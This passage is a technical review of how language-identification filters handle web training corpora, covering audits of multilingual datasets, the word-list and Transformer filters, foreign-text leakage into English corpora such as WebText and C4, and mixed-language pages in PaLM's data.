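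The spaced-out letters, which Caswell and colleagues call "antspeak", are common online and affect one or two languages in every major script. Most of the "Lambadi" corpus was Telugu typed this way, and most of the "Chechen" was Russian. About a quarter of the "Pular" corpus contained repeated characters, such as a long row of E's. When software extracts text from a PDF using the wrong encoding, it outputs strings of accented characters that aren't text in any language.

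Languages with their own script score 100% on test sets, but raters judged only 16% of the "Cherokee" corpus to be Cherokee. Some Cherokee letters resemble Latin ones, and people use them to decorate English text. Divehi also has its own script, but nobody seems to use it for decoration.

Closely related languages cause a different kind of error, in which the corpus fills with clean text in the wrong language. Nigerian Pidgin and English differ clearly in casual speech, but a formal sentence, such as one giving somebody's date of birth, can be identical in both. The Pidgin corpus picked up sentences from English product descriptions. Other corpora filled up with a related language that the model hadn't been trained to recognize. The group had trained its model on Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in the Cyrillic alphabet, but some speakers write both languages in Arabic script, and this text made up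 most of the "Uyghur" corpus. The Guinea-Bissau Creole corpus had both problems, since the creole is related to Portuguese, a common language, and to Papiamentu, which the model hadn't been trained on. None of the sentences that raters saw were in the creole.

### Word lists and a larger model

Caswell and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. One checks whole words, which the n-gram model doesn't use. In the simpler version, a filter keeps a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appear in a list of typically about 15,000 words for that language. This removes the English essay spam from the Oromo data, because few English words appear in the Oromo list. It does little for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English.

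For such cases they built short lists of distinctive words, and the filter keeps a sentence if it contains at least one of them. *Wetin* ("what"), for instance, is common in Pidgin and absent from English. To find these words, they compared how often a word $t$ occurs in the training text $D_l$ of language $l$ with how often it occurs online:

$$\text{distinctiveness}(t, l) = \frac{f(t, D_l)}{f(t, \text{internet})}.$$

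They estimated the denominator, a word's frequency on the whole web, from 7 million random web sentences. Dividing by this frequency penalizes a word heavily if it is also an English word but hardly at all if it is also a K'iche' word. This is useful because English is more likely to contaminate the data. Adding a factor that favors words found in few other languages improved the results slightly. They then lengthened each list until it matched a chosen share of the test sentences, such as 90%, and published the top 100 words for about 500 languages.

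The other repair replaces the n-gram model with a Transformer. It learned to identify languages from the clean labeled text while also learning to fill in missing text in the noisy crawl, a task that needs no labels. On test data, the average false positive rate fell from 0.0108% to 0.0068% with 212 languages and to 0.0061% with 624. This is a large improvement by the usual standards, but the imaginary language's 10,000 pages would still make up only about 0.16% of its corpus.

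The table shows the percentage of sentences that raters judged to be in the right language.

| Language | No filter | 20% known words | One distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Zhuang | 1 | 59 | 3 | 15 |
| Chechen | 24 | 84 | 49 | 98 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
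| Median, as published | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |
| Median of all 17 languages | 6.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 60.3 |

The paper's headline result is a rise in median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%, but these figures can be reproduced from its full table only by leaving out Cherokee. With all seventeen languages included, the medians are 6.0% and 60.3%. The improvement is still about tenfold, but the Transformer no longer has a clear lead over the simple word lists. The best repair depends on the language. The Transformer was far better on Bhojpuri, which resembles Hindi, while the word lists were far better on Oromo and Cherokee.

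The test sets were too clean to show how much correct text the filters discard, just as they had been too clean to show the original errors. On those sets, the Transformer kept 98.6% of the sentences in Ahirani, an Indian language related to Marathi, but the crawl figures imply a recall of roughly 26%. Raters judged 49.1% of the unfiltered "Ahirani" sentences correct. The Transformer removed 86.6% of the sentences, and 96.4% of the rest were correct. So out of every 100 crawled sentences, about 49 were in Ahirani, and about 13 of those survived. For Oromo, the same calculation gives a recall of about 16% for either word list, though that estimate rests on very few correct sentences.

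For the final crawl, the group ran a 600-language model over more than 100 billion pages, filtered the output with word lists, and then applied the Transformer. For languages outside the 100 largest, the Transformer cut 3.2 billion sentences to 600 million. Google released the word lists but not the crawl, so nobody outside the company can check the filtering.

### The audit of public corpora

Developers had meanwhile been training models on public multilingual corpora that nobody had read closely. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues audited 205 single-language corpora from five such datasets. Two of them, OSCAR and mC4, contain web text sorted by language. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain pairs of sentences that are meant to be translations of each other, for training translation systems.

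The group recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each corpus, a volunteer read 100 random lines, or all of them if there were fewer, and marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Correct lines could be full sentences, short phrases or boilerplate. Volunteers gave doubtful lines the benefit of the doubt, so the results are closer to an upper bound on quality than to an average. Checking 100 good English sentences took an English speaker under two minutes, while checking an unfamiliar language could take two hours.

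| Dataset | Identifier | Corpora rated | No correct line | Under half correct | Correct, languages weighted equally | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | fastText | 65 | 7 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | fastText | 20 | 1 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| ParaCrawl | CLD2 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| OSCAR | fastText | 51 | 7 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | CLD3 | 48 | 0 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

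Of the 205 samples, 15 contained no correct lines, and 87, including those 15, were less than half correct. These proportions don't apply to the datasets as a whole, because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora and on languages they could read. Not all of the errors were in language identification. In WikiMatrix, 68% of the lines were wrong translations, often pairs of sentences with the same structure but different facts, and only 6% were in the wrong language.

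OSCAR and mC4 are the better test of language filters. OSCAR's developers ran fastText's own identifier on single lines, and the audit found that all 23 of the rated corpora with more than 400 sentences were at least 81% correct, with English at 99%. The seven OSCAR corpora without a correct line had only 207 sentences in total. One was Somali, with 42 sentences, most of them runs of repeated characters. Somali has more than 20 million speakers, so the bigger failure there is that the filter found no real Somali.

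Caswell and colleagues had already checked the thirty smallest OSCAR corpora and found the same pattern, with a median of 89% correct and a median size of 39 sentences. They attribute it to fastText's training data, which wasn't balanced across languages, so the model assigns rare labels sparingly. Their own model, trained on balanced data, assigned them too often. The two checks of OSCAR also give an idea of how much raters differ, with 90% of the 29 Maithili sentences rated correct in one and 79% in the other.

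mC4 did worse, with 16% of lines in the wrong language when all languages count equally. The errors weren't confined to tiny languages. Marathi has more than 80 million speakers and nearly 8 million sentences in mC4, and half of the sampled lines were in another language. Much of the Shona corpus was Kinyarwanda, which CLD3 doesn't recognize, and much of the Hawaiian was, oddly, Twi. Three quarters of the Luxembourgish sample wasn't language at all. Corpora that were supposed to hold Chinese, Japanese or Bulgarian in Latin letters were mostly in other languages. mC4's developers used a different classifier from OSCAR's and labeled whole pages rather than lines, so the comparison can't show which choice did the harm.

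These errors didn't show in the overall quality of the datasets, because English alone makes up 43% of OSCAR's sentences and 36% of mC4's. Most developers had also tested their corpora on a handful of large languages. But the errors seem to affect models. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Over 21 languages, the share of correct lines had a rank correlation of 0.44 with translation quality (1 would mean that both measures put the languages in the same order). The correlation was 0.66 for the amount of text and 0.73 for the estimated number of correct sentences.

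### Can people rate a language they don't speak?

Since few projects can find a speaker for every language, Kreutzer and colleagues had people who didn't speak the languages repeat some of the ratings. These raters searched online for the pages that sentences came from, and the address or headline often identified the language. In six OSCAR corpora, they agreed with the speakers on 98% of lines. In ten CCAligned corpora, they agreed on 66% when choosing among all six labels and on 79% when deciding only whether a line was correct. Agreement on correctness ranged from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara.

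Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that outsiders can audit a corpus. That seems right when a corpus is full of junk. But a rater who is wrong on one line in five can't tell a corpus that is 95% correct from one that is 80% correct. The hardest cases are pairs of related languages, which outsiders are least likely to tell apart.

Running another classifier over the finished corpora did not reliably clean them. CLD3's average precision on the rated CCAligned lines was only 40.6%. A Transformer like the one from the 2020 crawl raised the median precision of the bad corpora from 13.8% to 43.9%, while recall fell by 77.5%. The share of correct sentences in the Lingala corpus rose from 8% to 80%, but the corpus shrank from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and lost half of its correct ones.

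### Wrong language codes

Some corpora were mislabeled for reasons other than classifier error. Datasets identify languages by short standard codes, and Kreutzer and colleagues found 83 that were invented, outdated or wrong. Seventy of these were in JW300, which they added for this check and which contains translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Forty-eight JW300 corpora have sign language codes but contain written text, mostly in English or Spanish, probably because the original pages had videos with sign language interpreters.

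Such mistakes can pass from one tool to the next. The code "als" officially means Tosk Albanian, but Wikipedia also uses it for its edition in Alemannic, a group of German dialects that includes Swiss German. The fastText identifier, which was trained on Wikipedia, inherited this use of the code, and OSCAR inherited it from fastText. A developer looking for Albanian under "als" in OSCAR would find Alemannic.

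Other language codes overlap. WikiMatrix has separate corpora for Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, and a fourth for Serbo-Croatian, which covers all three, so it's unclear what the fourth contains.

### What the rebuilt corpora changed

In January 2022, OSCAR's developers produced a new version, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues) presents partly as an answer to the two Google-led studies. fastText still labels each line, but the pipeline now assigns each page to the language with the most text on it. It keeps the page if the average confidence, weighted by line length, is at least 0.6, whereas earlier versions required 0.8 for each line. It also drops pages that consist mainly of short lines, and puts pages with a balance of languages into a separate multilingual corpus.

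Labeling whole pages kept them intact, but rare languages lost much of their text. The Alemannic corpus shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes, because a page with a few Alemannic lines and more German ones now counts as German. About 30 megabytes of lines labeled Alemannic ended up in the German corpus. These may include German that fastText mislabeled, quotations on German pages, and text from pages written entirely in Alemannic. Abadji and colleagues hadn't yet checked whether the smaller corpora were any cleaner.

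For *MADLAD-400*, Google's next corpus, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) followed the 2020 method more closely. They trained a Transformer language identifier on 498 languages and added web text from the earlier crawl to its training data. They gave rare languages somewhat less weight in training than before, so that the model would assign their labels less often. The filter removed a page if more than 20% of its sentences looked suspicious, for example because their label differed from the page's or they consisted mostly of capitalized words.

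Two of the developers then read 20 documents in each of the 498 languages. They dropped 79 languages, mostly because the corpus was largely noise or had hardly any documents left, and moved or renamed five corpora labeled with the wrong language. They didn't speak most of the languages, and they set a low bar, keeping anything that looked mostly plausible. A sample of 20 documents is enough to expose a corpus that is mostly junk, but if one document in ten is wrong, the sample will miss the problem about one time in eight.

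The word lists have proved the most durable idea. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a Hugging Face web corpus in more than a thousand languages, adapts them as a last step for rare languages. The developers measured the share of each corpus's documents that contained none of the language's distinctive words. This share was above 10% in roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, and in those they removed such documents unless the web address indicated the language. A manual check of three languages found gains in precision of almost 30% for some. Even so, in 1,320 of the 1,868 corpora in the final dataset, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so those corpora may be in the right language but contain little of how people use it.

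For large languages, recent corpora contain very little text in the wrong language. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages from a 30-trillion-token corpus. For 19 of these languages, the 95% confidence interval for the share of documents in the wrong language stays at or below 6%, and for English it is 0 to 1%. The exceptions are languages with a close relative. The interval is 66 to 75% for Bosnian, where most of the text was Serbian, and 19 to 31% for Asturian, where the wrong language was Spanish.

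The 23 are mostly large national languages and do not include Lombard, a group of dialects with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and Switzerland. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked Lombard corpora with the method of the 2021 audit, and a native speaker rated 100 examples from each. HPLT 3.0 has 1.6 million documents labeled Lombard, but only 12% of the sample was usable. Most of the rest was in other languages, including neighboring Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. None of the sample from the Lombard part of CulturaX, another web corpus, was in the wrong language, but 93% was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and bus stops. Only 1% of the 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs in Meta's NLLB data seemed to be good.

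Some developers now build a pipeline for a single language or a small family. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that Somali, which had no usable text in the old OSCAR, now has its own corpus, and that a native speaker judged all 20 documents in a random sample to be well-formed Somali. That is encouraging, but a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) go further and treat rare languages as a search problem. Almost all of a general classifier's work goes into distinguishing languages the user doesn't want, and it finds very little. GlotCC, a corpus built with the GlotLID classifier, contained just 49 pages in Réunion Creole, a French-based language with an active online community. Their program counts how many different words from a list, such as the ones Google published, appear on a page, without identifying the page's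 language. It drops pages that have too few of these words or that contain words typical of spam. In a Common Crawl snapshot of 2.6 billion pages, this removed at least 99% within a few hours. That can still leave up to 26 million pages for slower methods to sort, and telling one French-based creole from another remains the hardest part.

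## English-only corpora that contain other languages

An English filter lets through only a small share of foreign text, but researchers disagree about how much a model learns from it.

### GPT-2 and ten megabytes of French

OpenAI trained GPT-2, announced in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of web pages linked on Reddit that contained about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text after cleaning. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that OpenAI deliberately removed the non-English pages but doesn't explain how. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later open corpus also built from Reddit links, the removal was part of an undisclosed cleaning step, and OpenAI released neither the corpus nor the code.

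The team then tested whether GPT-2 could translate. They showed it a few pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign, and took the first sentence it generated as the translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, though the best such system scored 33.5.

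GPT-2's modest ability to translate French surprised its developers, because they had filtered non-English pages out of its training corpus, WebText. When they ran the language detector CLD2 over the corpus, it detected about 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the text. Research on translation without paired examples commonly used about 500 times as much French.

The real amount of French was probably larger. Radford and colleagues don't state whether CLD2 labeled whole pages or smaller pieces. They list French phrases from the middle of English pages, including one where the writer quotes "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and adds the translation in brackets. A detector that gives each page a single label would count none of these phrases as French.

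### Six corpora, line by line

Several research groups reported that English models did surprisingly well in languages they had supposedly never been trained on. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, suspected that the training data contained those languages. They ran fastText's language identifier on every line of five English corpora and of the first 50 million documents of a sixth, C4 (about 14% of it), then projected the C4 result to the full corpus. They counted a line as non-English if fastText labeled it as another language with a score above 0.6.

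They then read 200 random lines per corpus from those that fastText had flagged as non-English. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 200 were plain English and how many weren't language at all.

| Corpus | English tokens | Non-English tokens | Non-English share | Flagged, but English | Flagged, but not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (books) | 802 million | 322,000 | 0.04% | 26 | 2 |
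| English Wikipedia | 2.0 billion | 983,000 | 0.05% | 22 | 3 |
| Stories (story-like web pages) | 6.2 billion | 682,000 | 0.01% | 55 | 22 |
| OpenWebText (copy of WebText) | 6.4 billion | 18.6 million | 0.29% | 12 | 6 |
| CC-News (news sites) | 13.0 billion | 201 million | 1.5% | 6 | 0 |
| C4 (general web pages) | about 127 billion | 406 million | 0.22% | 3 | 1 |

The share for C4 is the figure Blevins and Zettlemoyer give for T5, the Google model trained on it. Their token counts imply about 0.32%, but both figures are small. RoBERTa, a Facebook model, was trained on the other five corpora, so 0.78% of its training data, or 222 million tokens, was not in English. Nine tenths of those tokens came from CC-News. Google's older BERT was trained only on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which had about 1.3 million non-English tokens.

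fastText found 2.5 million French tokens in OpenWebText, an outside group's reconstruction of WebText. At the corpus's average of about six bytes per token, that is roughly 15 megabytes, which makes OpenAI's figure of 10 megabytes of French in WebText plausible.

OpenWebText's developers filtered their corpus with fastText, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021). They gave each page one label and dropped the non-English pages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer used fastText to label the remaining text line by line and still found 18.6 million non-English tokens. The two runs may have used different thresholds, but a filter that labels whole pages also keeps any French paragraph on a mostly English page.

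Blevins and Zettlemoyer think the amount of non-English text in a corpus depends mainly on how developers collected it. Web crawls filtered by a classifier contain more foreign text than corpora that people have edited, such as Wikipedia. Stories doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it has the lowest share of foreign text even though, as Radford and colleagues point out, it is also a selection from Common Crawl. Its developers kept only the pages most similar to a set of short English test passages, which probably removed foreign text more thoroughly than a language filter would have.

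The most common non-English language in RoBERTa's data was Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens, just ahead of Spanish with 40.3 million. All but about 12,000 of the Albanian tokens came from CC-News, probably because a few Albanian news sites got into an English collection. C4 is far larger, but the 14% of it that Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined had only 14,400 Albanian tokens. One misclassified site can evidently contribute more foreign text than a general error rate would predict.

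### What the detector got wrong and what it missed

The reliability of fastText's flags depends heavily on the corpus. In Stories, 77 of the 200 flagged lines were either plain English or not language at all, compared with four in C4. Many of the English lines flagged in Stories were dialogue. Across all the corpora, the wrongly flagged lines tended to be short and often used non-standard English, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin ova dem trees" from BookCorpus.

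Non-English text is so rare in the small, clean corpora that false positives make up a large share of the flagged lines, so the estimates for those corpora are too high. These errors hardly affect the totals, because OpenWebText, CC-News and C4 contain nearly all of the non-English text, and 91% to 98% of the lines flagged in those three were at least partly non-English.

Most of the correctly flagged lines were entirely in another language. In C4, 22 of the 200 lines mixed English with another language, four contained a translation and one was English with a foreign name. The token count includes the English words on these lines, which is another reason it is slightly too high.

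The bigger gap is that Blevins and Zettlemoyer read only lines that fastText had flagged as non-English, so they never measured how much foreign text it missed. Their count leaves out a foreign line if fastText labels it English or gives it the right label with a score below 0.6, which is common for short lines. It also leaves out a French phrase inside an English sentence, because fastText gives each line only one label.

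Measuring how much foreign text the filter missed requires reading lines that it labeled English. If one in 1,000 of those lines in C4 were foreign and of average length, they would add about 127 million tokens, nearly a third of the published estimate of 406 million. A reader would have to check about 3,000 random lines to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Since almost all of the flags in C4 were right and the number of misses is unknown, the published estimate is better treated as a rough minimum than as a central estimate. It also assumes that the first 14% of the corpus resembles the rest.

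### Leaked text or similarity to English?

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether the leaked text explains why English models work in other languages. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on two kinds of task:

- Guessing hidden words in Wikipedia articles in 41 languages. The score is in bits per character, and lower is better.
- Labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, known as part-of-speech tagging, in about 50 languages. In one version the model stayed frozen, and they trained only a simple classifier on its output. In the other they also trained the model itself on the task.

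RoBERTa was much better than BERT at guessing hidden words, trailing the multilingual models by an average of 0.87 bits per character, compared with 2.51 for BERT. In tagging, RoBERTa averaged 12.5 points below XLM-R when frozen and 2.65 points below after training on the task.

For each model, they then ranked the languages by performance and compared that ranking with rankings by the amount of text in the training corpus and by grammatical similarity to English. A positive correlation in the table means that the model tended to perform better on languages with more training text or with grammar closer to English.

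| Task | Model (base size) | Amount of text | Closeness to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden words | BERT | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Guessing hidden words | RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tagging, frozen model | BERT | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Tagging, frozen model | RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tagging, frozen model | T5 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Tagging, trained model | BERT | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Tagging, trained model | RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.29 |

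For RoBERTa, the amount of leaked text is clearly a better predictor than closeness to English. For BERT in tagging, the two are about equal, and for T5, closeness to English is the better predictor. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute the weaker results to the tokenizers. T5's tokenizer replaced more than 40% of the pieces in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian with a placeholder for unknown text, so leaked text in those languages was of little use to the model. Once they controlled for languages in non-Latin scripts, T5's correlation with the amount of leaked text rose to 0.31. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and never needs the placeholder.

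That explanation is reasonable, but the languages that leak most into English corpora include Spanish, German and French, which are also fairly close to English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report the correlation for each factor separately and don't control for the other, so part of the apparent effect of leaked text could be due to similarity to English, and part of the apparent effect of similarity could be due to leaked text.

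Comparing BERT and RoBERTa on the same language roughly controls for that language's distance from English. BERT's corpus had about 4,000 Croatian tokens and RoBERTa's had 1.5 million. With the models frozen, tagging accuracy in Croatian was 80% for BERT and 93% for RoBERTa. For Finnish, with 7,000 and 1.9 million tokens, it was 71% and 77%. RoBERTa had no advantage where its corpus contained little text in the language. For Basque, with 7,000 tokens in RoBERTa's corpus, both models scored about 73%, below the 78% of a baseline that uses each word's most common tag. Estonian doesn't fit the pattern, since RoBERTa had 828,000 tokens and did no better than BERT. The two models also differ in their tokenizers and total training text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

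*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for the similarity explanation. The study used small models, each trained on text in a single language, and fed a sentence to one model and its translation to another. It then measured the similarity of the models' internal representations on a scale where 1 means they are identical apart from rotation and rescaling. The average score over 36 language pairs was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for randomly matched sentences. The best predictor of a pair's score was how similar the two languages' grammars were, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

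In another experiment, the English model's internal state for a country was rotated to fit the German model and then transplanted into it. The German model then gave that country's capital a higher probability in 80% of trials, compared with 49% for random states with similar statistics.

Leaked English text is unlikely to have caused this. Zhou and colleagues ran GlotLID on 5,000 lines from each training corpus and found at most 0.1% English in the corpora for the eight other main languages, or about 1 megabyte per model.

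This result is compatible with Blevins and Zettlemoyer's. Zhou and colleagues show that separately trained models arrive at similar structures, but they had to fit the rotation on translated sentences, and their experiment does not enable an English model to read German. An English model still needs some German text to learn where German words fit in its structure. If most of that structure already exists, though, a small amount of text may teach the model a lot, and possibly more in languages close to English.

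### Retraining without the foreign text

Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on text that contains only English to see what they lose. This would take a lot of compute. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, put the training time for even a 560-million-parameter model at about 93 days on 32 graphics processors. The experiment would also need a better way to remove foreign text than the filters that let it in.

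In early 2024, a developer known as RaiBP on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face ran a small version of the experiment, training four models from scratch on a portion of OpenWebText2. Each had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The model cards don't describe the datasets in detail. Judging by the names, the *training_full* run used all of the text, *training_bilingual* left out passages that mix languages, and *training_translation* left out translations. The last model, *gpt2 openwebtext2 first 30 chunks ablation non english*, was trained only on English text.

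The table shows each model's perplexity on 2,000 random Wikipedia articles per language. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Wikipedia language | All text | Mixed passages removed | Translations removed | English only | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.5 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.6 |
| German | 24.6 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 225.6 | 56.9 |
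| Spanish | 22.0 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 184.9 | 55.6 |
| French | 26.1 | 26.6 | 25.3 | 170.1 | 49.7 |
| Italian | 26.7 | 28.2 | 25.5 | 238.4 | 76.0 |
| Portuguese | 21.2 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 203.6 | not given |
| Dutch | 32.4 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 226.0 | not given |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. German looks easier than English in the first column, probably because the tokenizer cuts German words into more pieces than English ones, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess.

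Removing the non-English text multiplied perplexity in the six other languages by 6.5 to 9.6. Removing only mixed passages or translations had almost no effect, so the models must have learned these languages mainly from passages written entirely in them. The English-only model was slightly worse at English than the others, though the difference could be due to chance because there was only one run per dataset.

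But OpenWebText2 included all languages on purpose, so RaiBP removed far more text than a filter would have let through. The experiment shows, as most people expected, that a model does badly in languages missing from its training data.

The last column is more relevant because OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from a filtered corpus with only traces of other languages. Its French perplexity of 49.7 is much closer to that of the model trained on all the text than to the English-only model's 170.1, which suggests the traces helped. But GPT-2's English score shows that it is also a better model in general, and it's impossible to say how much of the difference comes from that.

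The quality of RaiBP's English-only dataset is also limited by the accuracy of its language detector. The developer published the detector's raw output on Hugging Face, with a language tag for every word. In an article about the NFL player Izzo, the detector tagged the four words starting at "Er, sideline" as German, presumably because *er* is German for "he". It also tagged the name of the football manager Jurgen Klopp as German. Both passages still counted as English overall, so these mistakes did no harm here, but they show that single words are weak evidence of a passage's language.

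Fu and colleagues filtered by script instead of using a classifier. Because English and Chinese have different scripts, they could purify the English part of mC4 by deleting every Chinese character, and the Chinese part by deleting every English letter. They then trained a small model from scratch on the purified text and, because of the cost, stopped before it had fully converged. The model still showed a slight ability to connect translations, which they attribute to the digits and symbols that both languages use and to the use of one set of parameters for both.

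This method probably comes as close to complete removal as any will, but it works only for languages in different scripts, so it couldn't remove French from an English corpus. The model was also trained on both languages, so the result concerns how a model links two languages and can't show what an English-only model would learn from a small amount of text in another language.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment with multilingual training data. Removing the bilingual text cut BLEU scores for translation by 56% and scores for answering questions across languages by less than 10%, with almost no effect on tests of understanding and reasoning. The effect of a small leak may therefore depend on its content as well as its size. A few pages with translations could affect translation but have little effect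 on other tasks.

None of these experiments isolates the case that Blevins and Zettlemoyer care about, in which a few tenths of a percent of foreign text gets past an English filter. Testing that would require training two models of the same design on the same English text, one with the leaked lines and one without. It would also require a reliable way to find the leaked lines, because fastText misses an unmeasured number of them, and those would stay in both corpora.

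### Newer corpora

Corpora have grown since C4, so the same share of non-English text now amounts to far more of it. The web part of Dolma has 2.28 trillion tokens according to Soldaini and colleagues, but the share of text that their English filter removed doesn't measure how much non-English text remained. If the remaining share were the same as C4's 0.22%, the web part would contain about 5 billion non-English tokens, more than twice the size of English Wikipedia in Blevins and Zettlemoyer's table. Dolma used a different classifier and threshold, so the true share could be higher or lower.

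Checking samples gives more direct estimates. The human check of English in HPLT 3.0 produced a range of 0 to 1%, which is too wide to distinguish a corpus like Stories from one like RoBERTa's training data.

The audit by Zhou and colleagues is more precise but relies on a classifier. GlotLID labeled 99.7% of the 5,000 English lines as English and gave no line another label with a score of 0.9 or higher. If GlotLID were always right, at most about 0.06% of the corpus could be clearly foreign. But about 15 lines, or 0.3%, got another label with a lower score, and 0.3% is about the level of contamination in C4. Some of those lines might have counted as foreign under Blevins and Zettlemoyer's threshold of 0.6. The estimate therefore depends partly on the threshold, and a person would have to read the 15 lines to determine how many are foreign.

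Blevins and Zettlemoyer studied only English corpora, so their work doesn't show how much foreign text gets into corpora in other languages. As base rates would suggest, English is more common in those corpora than their languages are in English ones. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) reports a fastText check of the training data for a set of Nordic models. FastText labeled about 3% of the Norwegian examples and 1% of the Danish ones as English, while the English corpus had only small amounts of the Nordic languages. Icelandic was the cleanest, with less than 0.5% English.

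Zhou and colleagues found 1.5% English in their Swahili corpus and 0.8% in Tagalog, against 0.08% in French. These are also classifier estimates.

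## Pages that mix languages: the case of PaLM

A filter that gives each page one label can't record that the page contains a second language. In 2023, researchers at Google and the University of Maryland measured the amount of bilingual text in the training data of PaLM, a large language model Google introduced in 2022. Their findings show what such a label misses, but they don't contradict any claim about filtering, because Google meant PaLM to be multilingual.

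### How a second language drops out of the score

fastText scores the average $h$ of a page's features against a vector $b_k$ for each language. Suppose a share $w$ of the features comes from English text with average $h_E$, and the rest from French text with average $h_F$. The score of language $k$, before the softmax, is then

$$b_k \cdot h = w\,(b_k \cdot h_E) + (1-w)\,(b_k \cdot h_F).$$

The mixed page gets a weighted average of the scores of its two parts, and the softmax exaggerates whatever difference remains. As an invented example, let the classifier be 99.9% sure of each part on its own, and ignore all other languages. The probability $p$ of English then follows from

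$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (2w-1)\times 6.9 .$$

| English share of the page | Probability of English |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.996 |
| 70% | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.80 |
| 55% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

A page that is 30% French gets an English score of 0.94, far above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 that Dolma and RefinedWeb use. Near the threshold, a sentence or two determines whether the filter keeps the whole page. At 0.65, it keeps all of a page that is 55% English, including the French, and drops all of a page that is 54% English. A multilingual pipeline that used 0.65 for every language would leave a page that is half English and half French out of both the English and French corpora.

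In real scores, related languages also get some of the probability. In *MaskLID*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) ran the OpenLID classifier on a sentence that starts in Turkish and ends with "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranked Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian, with English 15th. When the researchers removed most of the Turkish words, OpenLID labeled the rest English with a probability of 0.9999.

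Mixed text can also fail to reach the threshold for any language. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, tested OpenLID on code-switching, the use of two languages in one conversation or sentence. No language reached even a 0.3 threshold for 12% of the mixed Spanish–English sentences and 9% of the Indonesian–English ones, against 0.1% of the clean monolingual sentences in FLORES. The figure for Turkish–English was below 1%, so the loss depends heavily on the test set. Most of the mixed sentences are short social media posts, and whole pages would probably do better.

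### Searching PaLM's training data

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, half from social media conversations, 27% from filtered web pages, 13% from books, and the rest from code, Wikipedia and news. This text was packed into blocks of 2,048 tokens, often with several documents in one block. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) split the blocks at document boundaries. Each resulting "instance" is a whole document or a piece of one, so two unrelated documents in different languages aren't counted as one bilingual text.

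They then labeled every token with CMX, a tool that Zhang, Riesa and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Fast, Compact, Accurate Model for Language Identification of Codemixed Text*. A small neural network estimates the probability of each of 100 languages for a token, using its characters, its script, a word list and the tokens on either side. Choosing the most likely language for each token separately assigned an average of more than 1.7 languages to sentences written in only one. CMX therefore limits each input to one language or one of 100 fixed pairs, most of which include English, and picks the option with the highest total score. On mixed test text it labeled 93.4% of tokens correctly on average, compared with 73.9% for the better of two earlier tools.

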